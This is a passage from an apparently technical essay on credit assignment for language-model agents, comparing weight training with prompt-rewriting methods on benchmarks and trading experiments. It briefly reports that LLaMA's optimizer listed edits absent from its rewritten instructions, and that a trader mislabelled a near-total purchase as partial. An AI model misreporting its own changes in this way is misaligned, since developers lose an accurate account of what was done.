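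With a 7-billion-weight model, CCPO reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, its success rate on ALFWorld was 96.9%, compared with 75.3% for GRPO. The rate fell to 93.2% when all comparison steps counted equally, to 91.4% with historical credit alone, and to 84.6% with future credit alone. Extending both the history and the look-ahead from two steps to three reduced it to 91.4%, and cutting them to one reduced it to 86.7%. So both TRACE and CCPO did best with a horizon of a few steps, though the right length surely depends on the task.

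All three methods need access to the model's weights for training. HCAPO and TRACE also need token probabilities, and CCPO needs a model's internal representations. The methods also need many episodes. CCPO's training runs used 150 rounds of 16 tasks with eight attempts each, or 19,200 episodes. None of the credits these methods assign proves that a step caused the outcome. Zhang classes such scores as proxies until someone checks them against what happens when the step is changed, for example by replay.

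### What survives without weights

A developer who rents a model through an online service usually can't train its weights. Several of the tools above still work.

Baselines carry over directly to text, because subtracting an expected reward doesn't require a gradient. If the trader loses 3% in a week when the market falls 4%, it has beaten the market by one percentage point, but an optimizer model that sees only the loss may blame the trader's research. Subtracting the market's movement also reduces the noise. If it cut the trader's daily noise from 2% to 1%, detecting an edge of 0.1% a day would take about 1,570 days per instruction instead of 6,270. The shop agent's baseline is the usual success rate on the same kind of request, which corrects for a week of easy requests.

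Group comparison also carries over to text. If two of eight attempts at Mei's request succeed, an optimizer model can read the successes beside the failures and look for what differs. The figure of +1.73 doesn't help it, but because all eight attempts have the same customer and request, it can rule those out as the cause of the difference.

A short horizon may be the most useful idea to borrow. A model can estimate from the record whether the customer's prospects improved over the next two or three steps. This estimate is a rough temporal-difference error with a language model as the critic, and it can fail in the same way. If the model misses the mistake at step 2, it will attribute the failure to a later step.

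TRACE's calculation could in principle score a rented agent, because the frozen model that supplies the probabilities doesn't have to be the agent itself. An openly available model could read the transcripts, and the optimizer model could receive the resulting step scores. Tao and colleagues tested only versions of the model they were training, so this extension is plausible but untested. It would also suit search better than customer service, where the correct result is a database state that can't be expressed in a few words.

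Written advice can't be averaged the way many small gradients can. Suppose each episode's gradient contains ten times as much noise as signal. Averaging 10,000 of them shrinks the noise a hundredfold, so the signal is then ten times larger than the noise. But an optimizer model given "confirm before every change" and "act without asking" has to choose one or write a condition for when each applies. Text also loses fine gradations of credit, such as the lookup's 0.163, for the same reason.

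But the optimizer model can use background knowledge that a gradient lacks, such as that shops have return policies and that customers often mention a second request late. Whether this makes up for the missing averages is an empirical question.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, made the best-known direct comparison. Their method, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves the prompts of a system while its weights stay fixed. It works as follows:

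1. Split the training tasks into a feedback set, for finding faults, and a selection set, for comparing candidates. Put the starting system in a pool and score it on every selection task.
2. For each selection task, find the best score so far and the candidates that reached it. Set aside any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Draw a parent from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it holds the best score.
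3. If the system contains several prompts, choose one to edit, taking each in turn.
4. Run the parent on a small random batch of feedback tasks. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores, and any text the grader produced on the way to a score, such as an error message.
5. Give all this to a language model along with the current prompt. The model must attribute the successes and failures to elements of the prompt and write a new version.
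6. Run the new version on the same batch. If the average score does not improve, discard it. If it does, add the new version to the pool and score it on every selection task.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of episodes runs out. Return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

An optional step called Merge combines the best prompts from two lines of descent when each line has improved a different part of the system.

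The model assigns all the credit in step 5, when it reads the record, and no formula scores any step. In one case, the starting prompt for writing a second search query was one line naming its inputs and output. The final version was about a page long and told the model to search for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the region, the query should name the region.

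Under the selection rule in step 2, an instruction with a mediocre average can still be a parent if it has the best score so far on one kind of task, such as partial refunds. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the team always edited the current best and 5.1 when they kept a pool of the top four. Noise weakens the rule, because one lucky attempt can give a candidate the best score on a task.

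Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA and GRPO on six tasks with the model Qwen3 8B. GRPO got 24,000 episodes per task:

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
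| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks, and its average lead across all six was 6 points. It used most of its episodes to score candidates on the selection set. Counting only the episodes it learned from, it needed 79 to 737 to reach its best result.

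The table is strong evidence that rewriting text can learn from few episodes, but weaker evidence that it beats weight training in general. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA from 24,000 episodes and got worse on IFBench, which suggests that training was going badly there. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and they report a similar result when they trained all the weights. A better-tuned run might still have narrowed the gap. The tasks are also short, and none involves a customer who changes her mind or an action that causes a problem ten steps later, so they hardly test credit assignment over time.

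GEPA's advantage over GRPO was largest where the model lacked a procedure that can be explained in a paragraph, such as how to write a second query. GRPO won by 6 points on AIME, where the difficulty is doing the mathematics and advice helps less. Text can also be reused across models. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini by 9 points without changes, and there is no comparable way to move trained weights into another company's model.

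### PromptPO on delayed rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested tasks with truly late rewards. Their method, PromptPO, has a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write the policy as a Python program. The model first reads code that describes what the program can observe, what it can do, and how the reward works. It gets no description of how the environment responds to actions. It then writes ten candidate policies and a function that summarizes an episode. PromptPO runs all ten policies and shows the model the one with the highest return, and the model writes three or four sentences about how that policy performed. The next round begins with the history of the best policies from earlier rounds.

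The program differs from an instruction because no language model acts during the episode. In both cases, though, a fixed model rewrites the text after seeing outcomes for whole episodes. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill chose whole-episode feedback because they suspect that current models would struggle to reason over hundreds or thousands of individual steps.

PromptPO matched or beat the best conventional method in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as much interaction. Two kinds of environment, NoiseWorld and Point Maze, had strongly delayed rewards. NoiseWorld is a set of randomly generated 10-by-10 grids in which the agent loses a point per move and gains 1,000 at the goal. The grids also contain traps, and the agent has to discover how they behave. In Point Maze, the agent has up to 800 steps to move a ball to a target and gets no reward until the ball arrives.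 PromptPO equaled the best conventional method in every environment of both kinds, with far fewer episodes.

Yet on the grids, PromptPO found its best policy in the first round, before any feedback. The model wrote programs that estimated how the squares behave and then planned a route with a textbook algorithm. Good prior knowledge and ten tries were enough, so it didn't need to assign credit. Point Maze is better evidence about learning from delayed reward, because the policy improved over several rounds. On two harder grids, the agent had to visit two special squares in the right order before reaching the goal earned any reward. PromptPO and the conventional methods all failed to learn this, and both grids count among the 15 matches. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill told the model about the special squares in words, it wrote a policy that worked.

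PromptPO's four losses were all in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the policy must set the torque at each joint of a robot. PromptPO did well in another robotics suite, where the policy only had to specify where the hand should move. The comparison is also uneven by design, since the conventional methods started from random weights while Gemini had been trained on much of the internet. In one early test, PromptPO reproduced a maze's published layout from memory, so the researchers replaced the maze. This may not matter to someone choosing a method, because the method can still use that knowledge, but it means that the results measure Gemini's prior knowledge as much as how well it learned.

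### Later results, and when each side wins

Later results for GEPA are mixed. *ROMA* (2026) reports similar GEPA scores on HotpotQA (62.0) and AIME (30.0) but a lower score on the privacy task (85.6). Its comparison did not include GRPO.

Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, outperformed GEPA by using GRPO to train a smaller model that writes the agent's instructions. The agent's weights stay fixed, as in GEPA, but training the smaller model again averages many small gradients. On a puzzle about who is lying, the agent scored 52.5% with the original prompt, 67.5% with GEPA's prompt and 90.1% with the trained model's. On a task of finding errors in nested brackets, the scores were 63.3%, 79.2% and 91.3%.

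They also tested a simplified version of τ-bench in which the customer states everything in the first message. On the retail tasks, success rose from 73.9% to 82.6% with GEPA and to 91.3% with the trained writer. These percentages match 17, 19 and 21 successes out of 23, so the gap between the two methods may be only two tasks. The simplification also rules out the late request that caused the problem with Mei.

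Written criticism helped even this gradient-based method. When the writer could see earlier instructions with comments on their failures, training on the bracket task took 102 steps instead of 195, and the final score was about 3 points higher. This suggests that criticism speeds up learning, while the final score depends more on the underlying optimization. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) combines the two more closely, using the same rewards to train the agent's weights and to decide which candidate instructions to use more often.

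The strength of the fixed model matters as well. In Reflexion, an agent writes notes on its failures and rereads them on the next attempt. Tan and colleagues list its score on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-weight model as 42.7%, against 77.6% for GRPO. A small model may well be unable to carry out good advice. In Han and colleagues' tests, the much stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.4% on ALFWorld with no training, about the same as their best trained model. But on WebShop it scored 49.2%, against 79.4% for the small model trained with CCPO. Nobody had optimized Gemini's instruction for WebShop, so a better instruction might close part of that gap.

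Rewriting text is therefore likely to work better when episodes are scarce, the record shows why things went wrong, and a capable model is missing a rule that someone could write down. Training weights is likely to work better when episodes are plentiful and easy to run and the skill is hard to describe, as with joint torques, or when the model is too weak to follow advice. These conditions fit the results above, but none of the experiments compared the two approaches on the same long, noisy task with a strong agent.

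The shop could use either approach, because simulated customers can supply 24,000 conversations. The trader produces about 50 five-day results a year, so collecting 24,000 of them would take about 480 years of live trading.

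## Scoring an instruction over a window of steps

A single day's profit is mostly luck, and the trader produces too few results for its owner to wait for thousands of them. The usual compromise is to keep the instruction fixed for several days and give it one score for the whole period. Consecutive steps that share a score form a window. A longer window averages out more luck, but it leaves time for fewer revisions to the instruction, and the market may change before the window ends.

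### Adaptive-OPRO

Papadakis and colleagues use windows in Adaptive-OPRO, the method that revises their trader's instruction. It builds on OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), in which a language model reads earlier instructions with their scores and writes a new one. OPRO had worked on tasks that a model completes in one reply and a program grades immediately. Adaptive-OPRO replaces the immediate grade with a score for $K$ decisions:

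1. Keep the current instruction for $K$ decisions. The trader decides once a day and $K = 5$, so a window is one trading week.
2. Compute the return on investment (ROI), the change in the value of the portfolio as a fraction of its value at the start of the window. Convert it to a score:

$$s = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,100]}\,(50 + 250 \times \mathrm{ROI}).$$

3. Send the optimizer model this score with its brief, the earlier scored instructions and a summary of recent results.
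4. Use its new instruction for the next window if the draft keeps the fixed parts of the prompt.

The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 100 to 100. A week that breaks even therefore scores 50, a gain of 20% or more scores 100, and a loss of 20% or more scores 0.

Step 4 checks only the form of the draft. Adaptive-OPRO doesn't test whether the new instruction leads to better trading than the old one, and it has no rule for returning to an earlier instruction after a bad week. The optimizer model has to infer from the history that an earlier version did better, so the method depends heavily on how well the scores distinguish better instructions from worse ones.

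If luck typically moves the return by 2% a day, the five-day noise is 4.5%, as before, and multiplying by 250 gives a typical random error of 11.2 points. An instruction that earns an extra 0.1% a day adds 0.5% over the week, or 1.25 points. The multiplier scales both numbers equally, so changing it would not make the instruction's effect easier to distinguish from luck. Comparing two weeks is even harder because the difference between their scores has a typical random error of 15.8 points.

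In one published example, OpenAI's GPT-o3 traded shares of the drug company Eli Lilly, and its scores rose from 43.2 to 56.6. The optimizer model attributed the rise to more concise and better structured prompts. It then added a five-step workflow and a risk checklist, although its instructions discouraged mandatory procedures, and predicted a further improvement. The next score was 67.6, which Papadakis and colleagues take as confirmation of the optimizer's analysis. But both rises, of 13.4 and 11 points, are smaller than the random error in a comparison of two weeks, so they are weak evidence for the optimizer's explanation, although it may be right.

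A five-day window can still reveal a large mistake. If one instruction loses 1% a day compared with another, the expected gap is 12.5 points, and the better one will score higher nearly four times in five.

### The trading experiment

The experiment ran from April 28 to June 28, 2025, which included 43 trading days, enough for eight full windows. Each agent started with $100,000 and traded a single stock. Eli Lilly represented a falling, volatile market, ExxonMobil a flat one and Nvidia a rising one. The team tested seven model configurations: GPT-o3, GPT-o4-mini, LLaMA 3.3-70B, two sizes of Qwen3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. In each configuration, the same model traded and rewrote the instruction. The team compared this method with a fixed instruction that experts had refined by hand and with weekly reflection, in which a model comments on recent trades. They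 ran every combination three times.

The table gives average returns across the seven configurations, in percent, beside the results of simple rules that use no language model:

| Stock | Fixed instruction | Weekly reflection | Adaptive-OPRO | Buy and hold | Best other simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | −5.8 | −6.2 | 1.3 | −8.6 | 6.9 |
| ExxonMobil | −2.4 | −3.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
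| Nvidia | 24.7 | 23.5 | 29.9 | 41.3 | 36.8 |

Adaptive-OPRO had a higher average return than the fixed instruction in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and stock. On Eli Lilly, its return was higher with all seven models, by between 3 and 15 percentage points, and GPT-o3 improved most, from −6.1% to 9.0%. Three of the four exceptions were on ExxonMobil, where LLaMA fell from −0.4% to −1.1%, Claude without thinking fell from −4.5% to −5.1%, and Claude with thinking stayed at about −1.0%. The fourth was the larger Qwen model on Nvidia, which fell from 43.9% to 41.3%.

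The simple rules were hard to beat. On Eli Lilly, only the two GPT configurations beat a rule that compares the price with its recent average, which earned 6.9%. Only the same two beat buying and holding on ExxonMobil, and only LLaMA and the smaller Qwen did so on Nvidia. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because the team tried several averaging periods for each market and reported a strong one. The choice of period matters a great deal, since the price-average rule earned 14.0% on Nvidia in one of the paper's tables and 36.8% in another.

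On Nvidia, part of the improvement came from trading less. LLaMA averaged 13 trades under the fixed instruction and 1.3 under the revised ones, where its 42.1% return was close to the 41.3% from holding the stock. An instruction to trade less is useful in a rising market, but it would have cost money on Eli Lilly.

The 17 wins out of 21 are weaker evidence than the same result from independent comparisons, because all 21 comparisons come from three price histories over the same two months. The three repeated runs measure how much the models vary on identical prices, so they can't show how the methods would do in another market. The simulator also leaves out slippage, the difference between a trade's expected and actual price. Such omissions are common. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents on their own decisions and found that only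 50 reported splitting their data in time order and only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

The experiment also had no agents whose instructions were rewritten without scores. The optimizer model's brief contains general advice, such as keeping prompts simple and being specific about goals. A model that followed this advice and ignored the scores might also have improved the original instruction. The experiment supports rewriting the prompt, at least for these models and stocks, but it doesn't establish that the weekly scores helped the optimizer model decide what to change. Shuffling the scores for one group of agents would test this directly.

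The rewriting also varied in quality. GPT models tended to turn vague advice into conditions for placing an order, while Claude kept adding procedures. LLaMA's lists of changes often included edits that did not appear in the new text. A developer who trusts such a list could credit a sentence that doesn't exist, so comparing the old and new text directly is safer.

The paper also shows a score for a "Prompt 11", though it is unclear how eight windows would produce that many prompts. It lists GPT-o4-mini under the identifier of GPT-4o mini, a different model, so it is unclear which of the two had the second-largest gain on Eli Lilly.

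### Weekly reflection and the correlation of −0.78

Weekly reflection uses the same week of evidence to advise the trader, leaving the instruction unchanged. A reviewing model reads the trader's decisions and writes three to five sentences of advice, which the trader reads before its later decisions. Reflection did better than the fixed instruction in 10 of 21 combinations, about what chance would give, and its average return was slightly lower on all three stocks. In a further test on five of the configurations, Adaptive-OPRO did better alone than with daily reflection in 11 of 15 cases.

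Papadakis and colleagues trace one loss. The larger Qwen model bought Eli Lilly at $870.44 and sold at $825.12 on May 2 after the price fell. On May 5 the reviewer criticized this "binary approach" and recommended partial entries and exits. The trader immediately bought 115 shares at $815, citing the advice, and sold them two days later at $780.50. It would have avoided this second loss, $3,967.50, by staying in cash.

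The team blames the reflection for the loss, and the trader's explanation connects the purchase to it. But the trader spent $93,725, 99% of its cash, on 115 shares. It called this a partial re-entry, though it was the opposite of what the reviewer had recommended. Buying half as many shares would have halved the loss. An optimizer model that deleted the advice because of this loss would be correcting the wrong fault, although advice that a trader misapplies so easily may not be worth keeping.

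The team also concludes, more broadly, that reflection harms models that were already trading well. It bases this on Eli Lilly, where the change in return under reflection had a correlation of −0.78 with the return under the fixed instruction. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.)

The calculation can't support this. Let $x$ be a model's return with the fixed instruction and $y$ its return with reflection. The change is $y - x$, so a lucky result for the fixed instruction raises $x$ and lowers the change by the same amount. Even if $x$ and $y$ were completely unrelated, the correlation would be

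$$\mathrm{corr}(x,\, y-x) = -\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}},$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of returns. For the seven configurations these are 3.54 and 2.23 percentage points, which gives −0.85. The observed −0.78 is slightly weaker than two unrelated columns of numbers would produce. The paper's significance test compares it with 0, which is the wrong comparison.

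The direct correlation between $x$ and $y$ is +0.61, so models that did well without reflection tended to do well with it, though seven points are too few to be confident even of that. A fairer test would rank the models using one group of runs and measure the change using another, so that the same random variation wouldn't affect both.

### How long the window should be

Papadakis and colleagues chose five days to reduce noise and to capture delayed effects, and they report no tests of other lengths. The trade-off is easy to work out if conditions drift steadily. Suppose that the expected daily profit under an instruction changes by $d$ each day, and luck has variance $\sigma^2$ a day. The average of the last $K$ days has a variance of $\sigma^2/K$. It also describes conditions as they were about $K/2$ days ago, so it is out of date by $Kd/2$. The expected squared error is

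$$E(K) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K^2 d^2}{4}.$$

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{K^2} + \frac{K d^2}{2} = 0, \qquad K = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With daily noise of 2%, the best windows are:

| Drift in expected daily profit | Best window | Typical error in estimated daily profit |
|---|---|---|
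| 0.25 points a day | 5 days | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 points a day | 9 days | 0.8 points |
| 0.05 points a day | 15 days | 0.6 points |
| 0.01 points a day | 43 days | 0.4 points |
| 0.001 points a day | 200 days | 0.2 points |

A five-day window is best only if expected profit changes by 0.25 percentage points every day. At that rate, an instruction that used to break even would be making or losing about 5% a day after a month, which is unrealistically fast. Noise and drift alone therefore favor windows of several weeks or months. Even with windows that long, the errors are larger than the 0.1% daily edge the owner might hope to find.

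The formula leaves out the value of revising the instruction. In a 43-day test, a five-day window allows eight scores, a 15-day window allows two, and a 43-day window allows one, which arrives when the test is over. If the first instruction has an obvious fault, revising it early on poor evidence may be worth more than getting an accurate score later. Longer windows become more useful once the obvious faults are fixed, so it would make sense to lengthen the window over time.

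Kim and colleagues tested the interval between revisions. They tried four intervals in their one-month trials of January, April and September 2025. The last row below averages their results for the same tool-using agent with a fixed instruction. The Sharpe ratio is average return divided by its variability, scaled to a year:

| Revision interval | Average monthly return | Average Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
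| 1 day | 0.16% | 1.92 |
| 3 days | 0.97% | 3.25 |
| 5 days | 1.78% | 3.67 |
| 7 days | 1.54% | 3.50 |
| Never | 1.15% | 2.59 |

Revising every day was worse than never revising, on both measures. Kim and colleagues suggest that daily revision overreacts to single days. The gap between five and seven days is too small to mean much, since returns in a single month typically varied by about a point between repeated runs. With a seven-day interval, only two revisions can take effect in a month, so the results in that row still depend heavily on the original instruction.

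For the shop agent, the natural unit is a conversation. When half of conversations succeed, their outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the shop handles 100 conversations a day and the success rate drifts by one percentage point a day, then $d$ is 0.0001 per conversation and the best window is 368 conversations, or less than four days. The shop gets much more evidence than the trader before conditions change.

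Nobody knows $d$ in advance, and real markets often change suddenly. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) addresses the first problem by choosing the window from the data. Its error bound for the most recent $r$ samples has the same two parts, one that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{r}$ and one that depends on how far conditions moved during that time. With high probability, the chosen window's error is within a constant factor of the best such bound, even though the algorithm never learns the rate of drift. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) starts with a window of one sample and uses a statistical test to decide whether to keep considering longer ones.

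These methods would suit a shop with hundreds of daily conversations better than a trader with one profit figure a day. They also need the instruction to stay the same during the window, because rewriting it would look like a change in the environment. Another approach keeps the windows short but combines their scores, giving older scores less weight.

### Profit that arrives under the next instruction

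So far, each score has included only the results of the instruction being scored. But the portfolio carries over between windows, so a share bought under one instruction may rise in price under the next.

Suppose that the profit from each decision arrives exactly two days later, and that an instruction that earns 0.5% a day replaces one that only broke even. Five days of its decisions earn 2.5%, which should score 56.25. But only the profit from the first three days arrives before the window closes, so the instruction is credited with 1.5% and scores 53.75. The remaining 1% counts toward the next instruction and raises its score by 2.5 points. Even if that next instruction is slightly worse, the optimizer model may rate it higher.

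This resembles a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a version in which each reward arrives after a random delay. The learner sees only the total that arrives each round and doesn't know which earlier choices produced it. Here the arms are instructions and the total is the day's profit.

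Their answer is to switch rarely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average delay is $E[\tau]$ rounds, then late rewards change the expected total from an uninterrupted run by at most $E[\tau]$. Over $n$ rounds, the average is therefore off by at most

$$\frac{E[\tau]}{n}.$$

With an average delay of two rounds, the bound is 0.4 for a run of five rounds and 0.1 for a run of 20.

In each phase, the algorithm plays each remaining arm for a long run, averages the rewards that arrive, and drops any arm whose average trails the leader's by more than a set tolerance. Before the next phase, it halves the tolerance and plays one surviving arm for a "bridge period", discarding the results so that late rewards from one phase don't affect comparisons in the next.

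The theoretical cost of losing the labels is surprisingly small. Regret is the expected reward that a learner gives up by not always choosing the best arm. With $N$ arms and $T$ rounds, the bound on regret grows as

$$\sqrt{NT\log N} + N\,E[\tau],$$

provided that the learner knows the average delay and a limit on the longest delay, and the limit isn't too large. The first term is roughly the ordinary cost of learning which arm is best, and delay only adds the second. A learner that can see which choice earned each reward has a bound of almost the same form, and it doesn't need to know the delay.

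The run length needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ between arms also has two parts. The part due to noise grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, and the part due to delay grows roughly as $E[\tau]/\Delta$. Halving $\Delta$ therefore quadruples the first part but only doubles the second, so for the small edges a trader might realistically gain, noise is a bigger obstacle than delay.

The guarantees also fit the trader poorly because they assume a fixed set of arms in stable conditions, while an improvement loop keeps generating new instructions in a changing market. They also concern long runs. Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated two arms with success rates of 50% and 60% over 250,000 rounds. When delays averaged 50 rounds and varied widely, one version of the algorithm had only just eliminated the worse arm by the end.

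The practical lessons are easier to apply. The trader could discard the first two days after each revision, treating them as a short bridge period. In a five-day window, this leaves three days and makes the average daily profit about 1.3 times as noisy, so discarding days works better with longer windows.

Where possible, it's better to label each action with the version of the instruction that produced it. The shop agent can store the version with every conversation. When a customer complains a week later, the owner can use the order number to find the version that was in use. The trader can label its orders in the same way, but this is only a partial solution, because continuing to hold a share is also a decision. At each revision, the owner could calculate what the inherited portfolio would have earned if the trader had left it alone, and credit the new instruction with the difference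 between the actual return and that figure.

The log should also cover the software around the model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which covers six months and two systems, attributes the agents' behavior more to this software than to the models' reasoning. One slider setting, for example, accounted for 62% of liquidations, the forced closing of losing positions. If a user moves such a slider in the same week as a revision, any resulting losses may be wrongly attributed to the instruction. The paper recommends a ledger that records where each decision came from.

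Some outcomes take time to appear. Suppose 20% of the shop's customers reopen their cases, half of them after more than a week. If the shop scores conversations after one week, a new instruction appears to succeed 90% of the time, while an equally good older one, whose late reopenings have all been recorded, shows its true rate of 80%. The shop should wait the same two or three weeks after every conversation before counting it, even though the optimizer model will then work with older evidence.

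### Overlapping windows, different weeks and clipped losses

Calculating a five-day return every day gives a developer 39 windows over 43 days instead of eight, but neighboring windows share four of their five days. Treating them as independent would put the random error in the average score at 1.8 points, when it is actually about 3.8. Counting days, or using windows that don't overlap, avoids understating the error. Windows that cross a revision also mix the results of two instructions, so the developer should leave them out.

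Even when windows don't overlap, instructions are scored on different weeks. Nvidia rose 41.3% during the experiment, or about 4.1% every five days. An instruction to buy and hold the stock would average about 60 points on Nvidia and about 47 on Eli Lilly. Eli Lilly fell from $898 to $794 in its first week, which lowers a fully invested trader's score by 29 points regardless of what else its instruction contains. Subtracting the stock's own return removes most of this effect, but testing both instructions on the same days is better when the setting allows it.

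Clipping can rank instructions wrongly when losses are very large, because a loss of 20% and a loss of 45% both score 0. An instruction that gains 6% in each of four weeks and loses 45% in the fifth scores 65, 65, 65, 65 and 0, for an average of 52. An instruction that gains 0.5% every week averages 51.25. The first ranks higher even though it has lost 31% of the money. Without clipping, it would average 39.5.

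Papadakis and colleagues use the clip to keep unusual weeks from dominating. It probably had little effect in their experiment, because average drawdowns (falls from an earlier peak) rarely approached 20% even over two months. But clipping could be disastrous for an agent trading with borrowed money. The owner can still rank instructions by a clipped score, but should also give the optimizer model the unclipped return and reject any instruction whose losses exceed a fixed limit.

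The score also ignores risk. GPT-o3's revised instruction gave the trader the goal of "cumulative risk-adjusted performance", but the score measured only return. Two instructions that each led to a 3% return would get the same 57.5 points, even if the trader had nearly lost half the portfolio under one of them.

### Later trading agents

Kim and colleagues included a version of the ATLAS approach in their own tests. It revised only the trading strategy, while their full method could also change how the agent used its tools. The monthly returns, in percent, averaged over three runs, were:

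| Month | Fixed instruction, with tools | ATLAS-style revision | Full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 5.10 |
| April 2025 | −4.71 | −6.85 | −6.60 |
| September 2025 | 4.86 | 4.78 | 6.84 |
| November 2025 | −2.24 | −1.16 | −1.07 |
| February 2026 | 2.29 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| April 2026 | 4.73 | 2.23 | 3.69 |

The ATLAS-style version beat the fixed instruction in three of six months, and the full version beat it in four. The runs used GPT-5-mini for the first three months and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other three. The full version still led in the same three months with a 0.1% fee on every trade, so heavy trading doesn't explain its successes.

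Both methods did worse than the fixed instruction in both Aprils. In April 2025 the market fell sharply and then recovered. The fully revised agent held 27% of its portfolio in cash on average, compared with 17% for the fixed one, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it may have missed part of the recovery. Weekly revision could easily produce this pattern, because a cautious instruction based on a bad week would take effect as prices recovered. This explanation fits April 2026 less well, because the market rose through most of the month. The revised agent still held 40% in cash, while a simpler agent without tools or revisions held 4% and earned 11.6%.

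Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHARP* that free-form rewriting after noisy profits leads to this kind of drift, because the optimizer model can't distinguish a faulty rule from bad luck. They replace the live weekly window with past data. Their trader follows a limited set of numbered rules. In each round, the system replays four months of market history, one model looks for recurring faults in the 20 worst days, and another proposes small edits. The system then tests the edited rules on a further month and keeps them only if their return above a benchmark falls no more than a small tolerance below the best so far. After five rounds, it freezes the best rules for a two-month test.

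This gives each revision a much longer record than five days, and a test it can fail. When Chen and colleagues replaced the structured rules with free-form reflection, the return on a group of technology stocks fell from about +33% to −12%. The difference is striking, but it comes from one group of stocks. The validation period is also only a month, and after five rounds the surviving rules may partly fit chance events in that month. Freezing the rules for two months also means the trader can't adapt them if the market changes on the second day.

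Replaying history works for a small trader because its orders barely affect prices. The shop can't replay last week's conversations this way, because Mei would have written something else if the agent had replied differently.

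## Carrying evidence from one update to the next

The trader's owner can keep the five-day window and still use older evidence by averaging each new score with earlier ones. This works well for numbers, but written criticism is harder to combine, and researchers have tried several substitutes for averaging.

### Averaging the scores

A running mean gives every score the same weight. After the $n$th score $s_n$, the program computes

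$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{s_n - m_{n-1}}{n}.$$

If the scores are independent and conditions stay the same, the mean of $n$ scores has $1/n$ the variance of a single score. But the hundredth score moves the mean by only a hundredth of the gap between that score and the previous mean, so a long-running mean barely moves when conditions change.

An exponential average gives the newest score a fixed weight $\alpha$:

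$$m_k = (1-\alpha)\,m_{k-1} + \alpha\, s_k.$$

A score that is $j$ updates old then has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. Once the average has run for a while, its variance is the sum of the squared weights times the variance $\sigma^2$ of one score:

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{2j} = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{0.2}{1.8}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{9}.$$

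The average age of the evidence is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} j\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^j = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = 4 \text{ updates}.$$

A plain average of the last nine scores has the same variance and the same average age. For the trader, the typical random error in a weekly score falls from 11.2 points to 3.7, but the evidence is on average four weeks older. Other weights trade one for the other:

| Weight on the newest score | Variance left | Average age | Age for weekly scores |
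|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 update | 5 trading days |
| 0.2 | 1/9 | 4 updates | 20 trading days |
| 0.1 | 1/19 | 9 updates | 45 trading days |
| 0.05 | 1/39 | 19 updates | 95 trading days |

In an improvement loop, these scores usually belong to different instructions. GPT-o3's scores on Eli Lilly were 43.2, 56.6 and 67.6, each under a new instruction. An exponential average that starts at the first score and gives each new score a weight of 0.2 would go from 43.2 to 45.9 to 50.2. This average measures the loop's recent performance but gives little information about the newest instruction. If a revision raises the true score by 10 points, the average rises by 2 points after one update and by only 5.9 after four.

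The smoothed score is more useful as a baseline. If the owner compares this week's score with last week's, the difference has a typical random error of 15.8 points. Comparing this week's score with the exponential average of earlier scores reduces the error to 11.8. More smoothing can't bring it below 11.2, because the newest instruction has only one score. To learn more about that instruction, the owner has to score it again.

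### When to forget

If the owner keeps several instructions and can return to any of them, choosing among them is again a bandit problem with instructions as arms, but now the arms' average rewards change. UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard approach for stable conditions, plays the arm with the highest sum of average reward and an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for arms with fewer plays.

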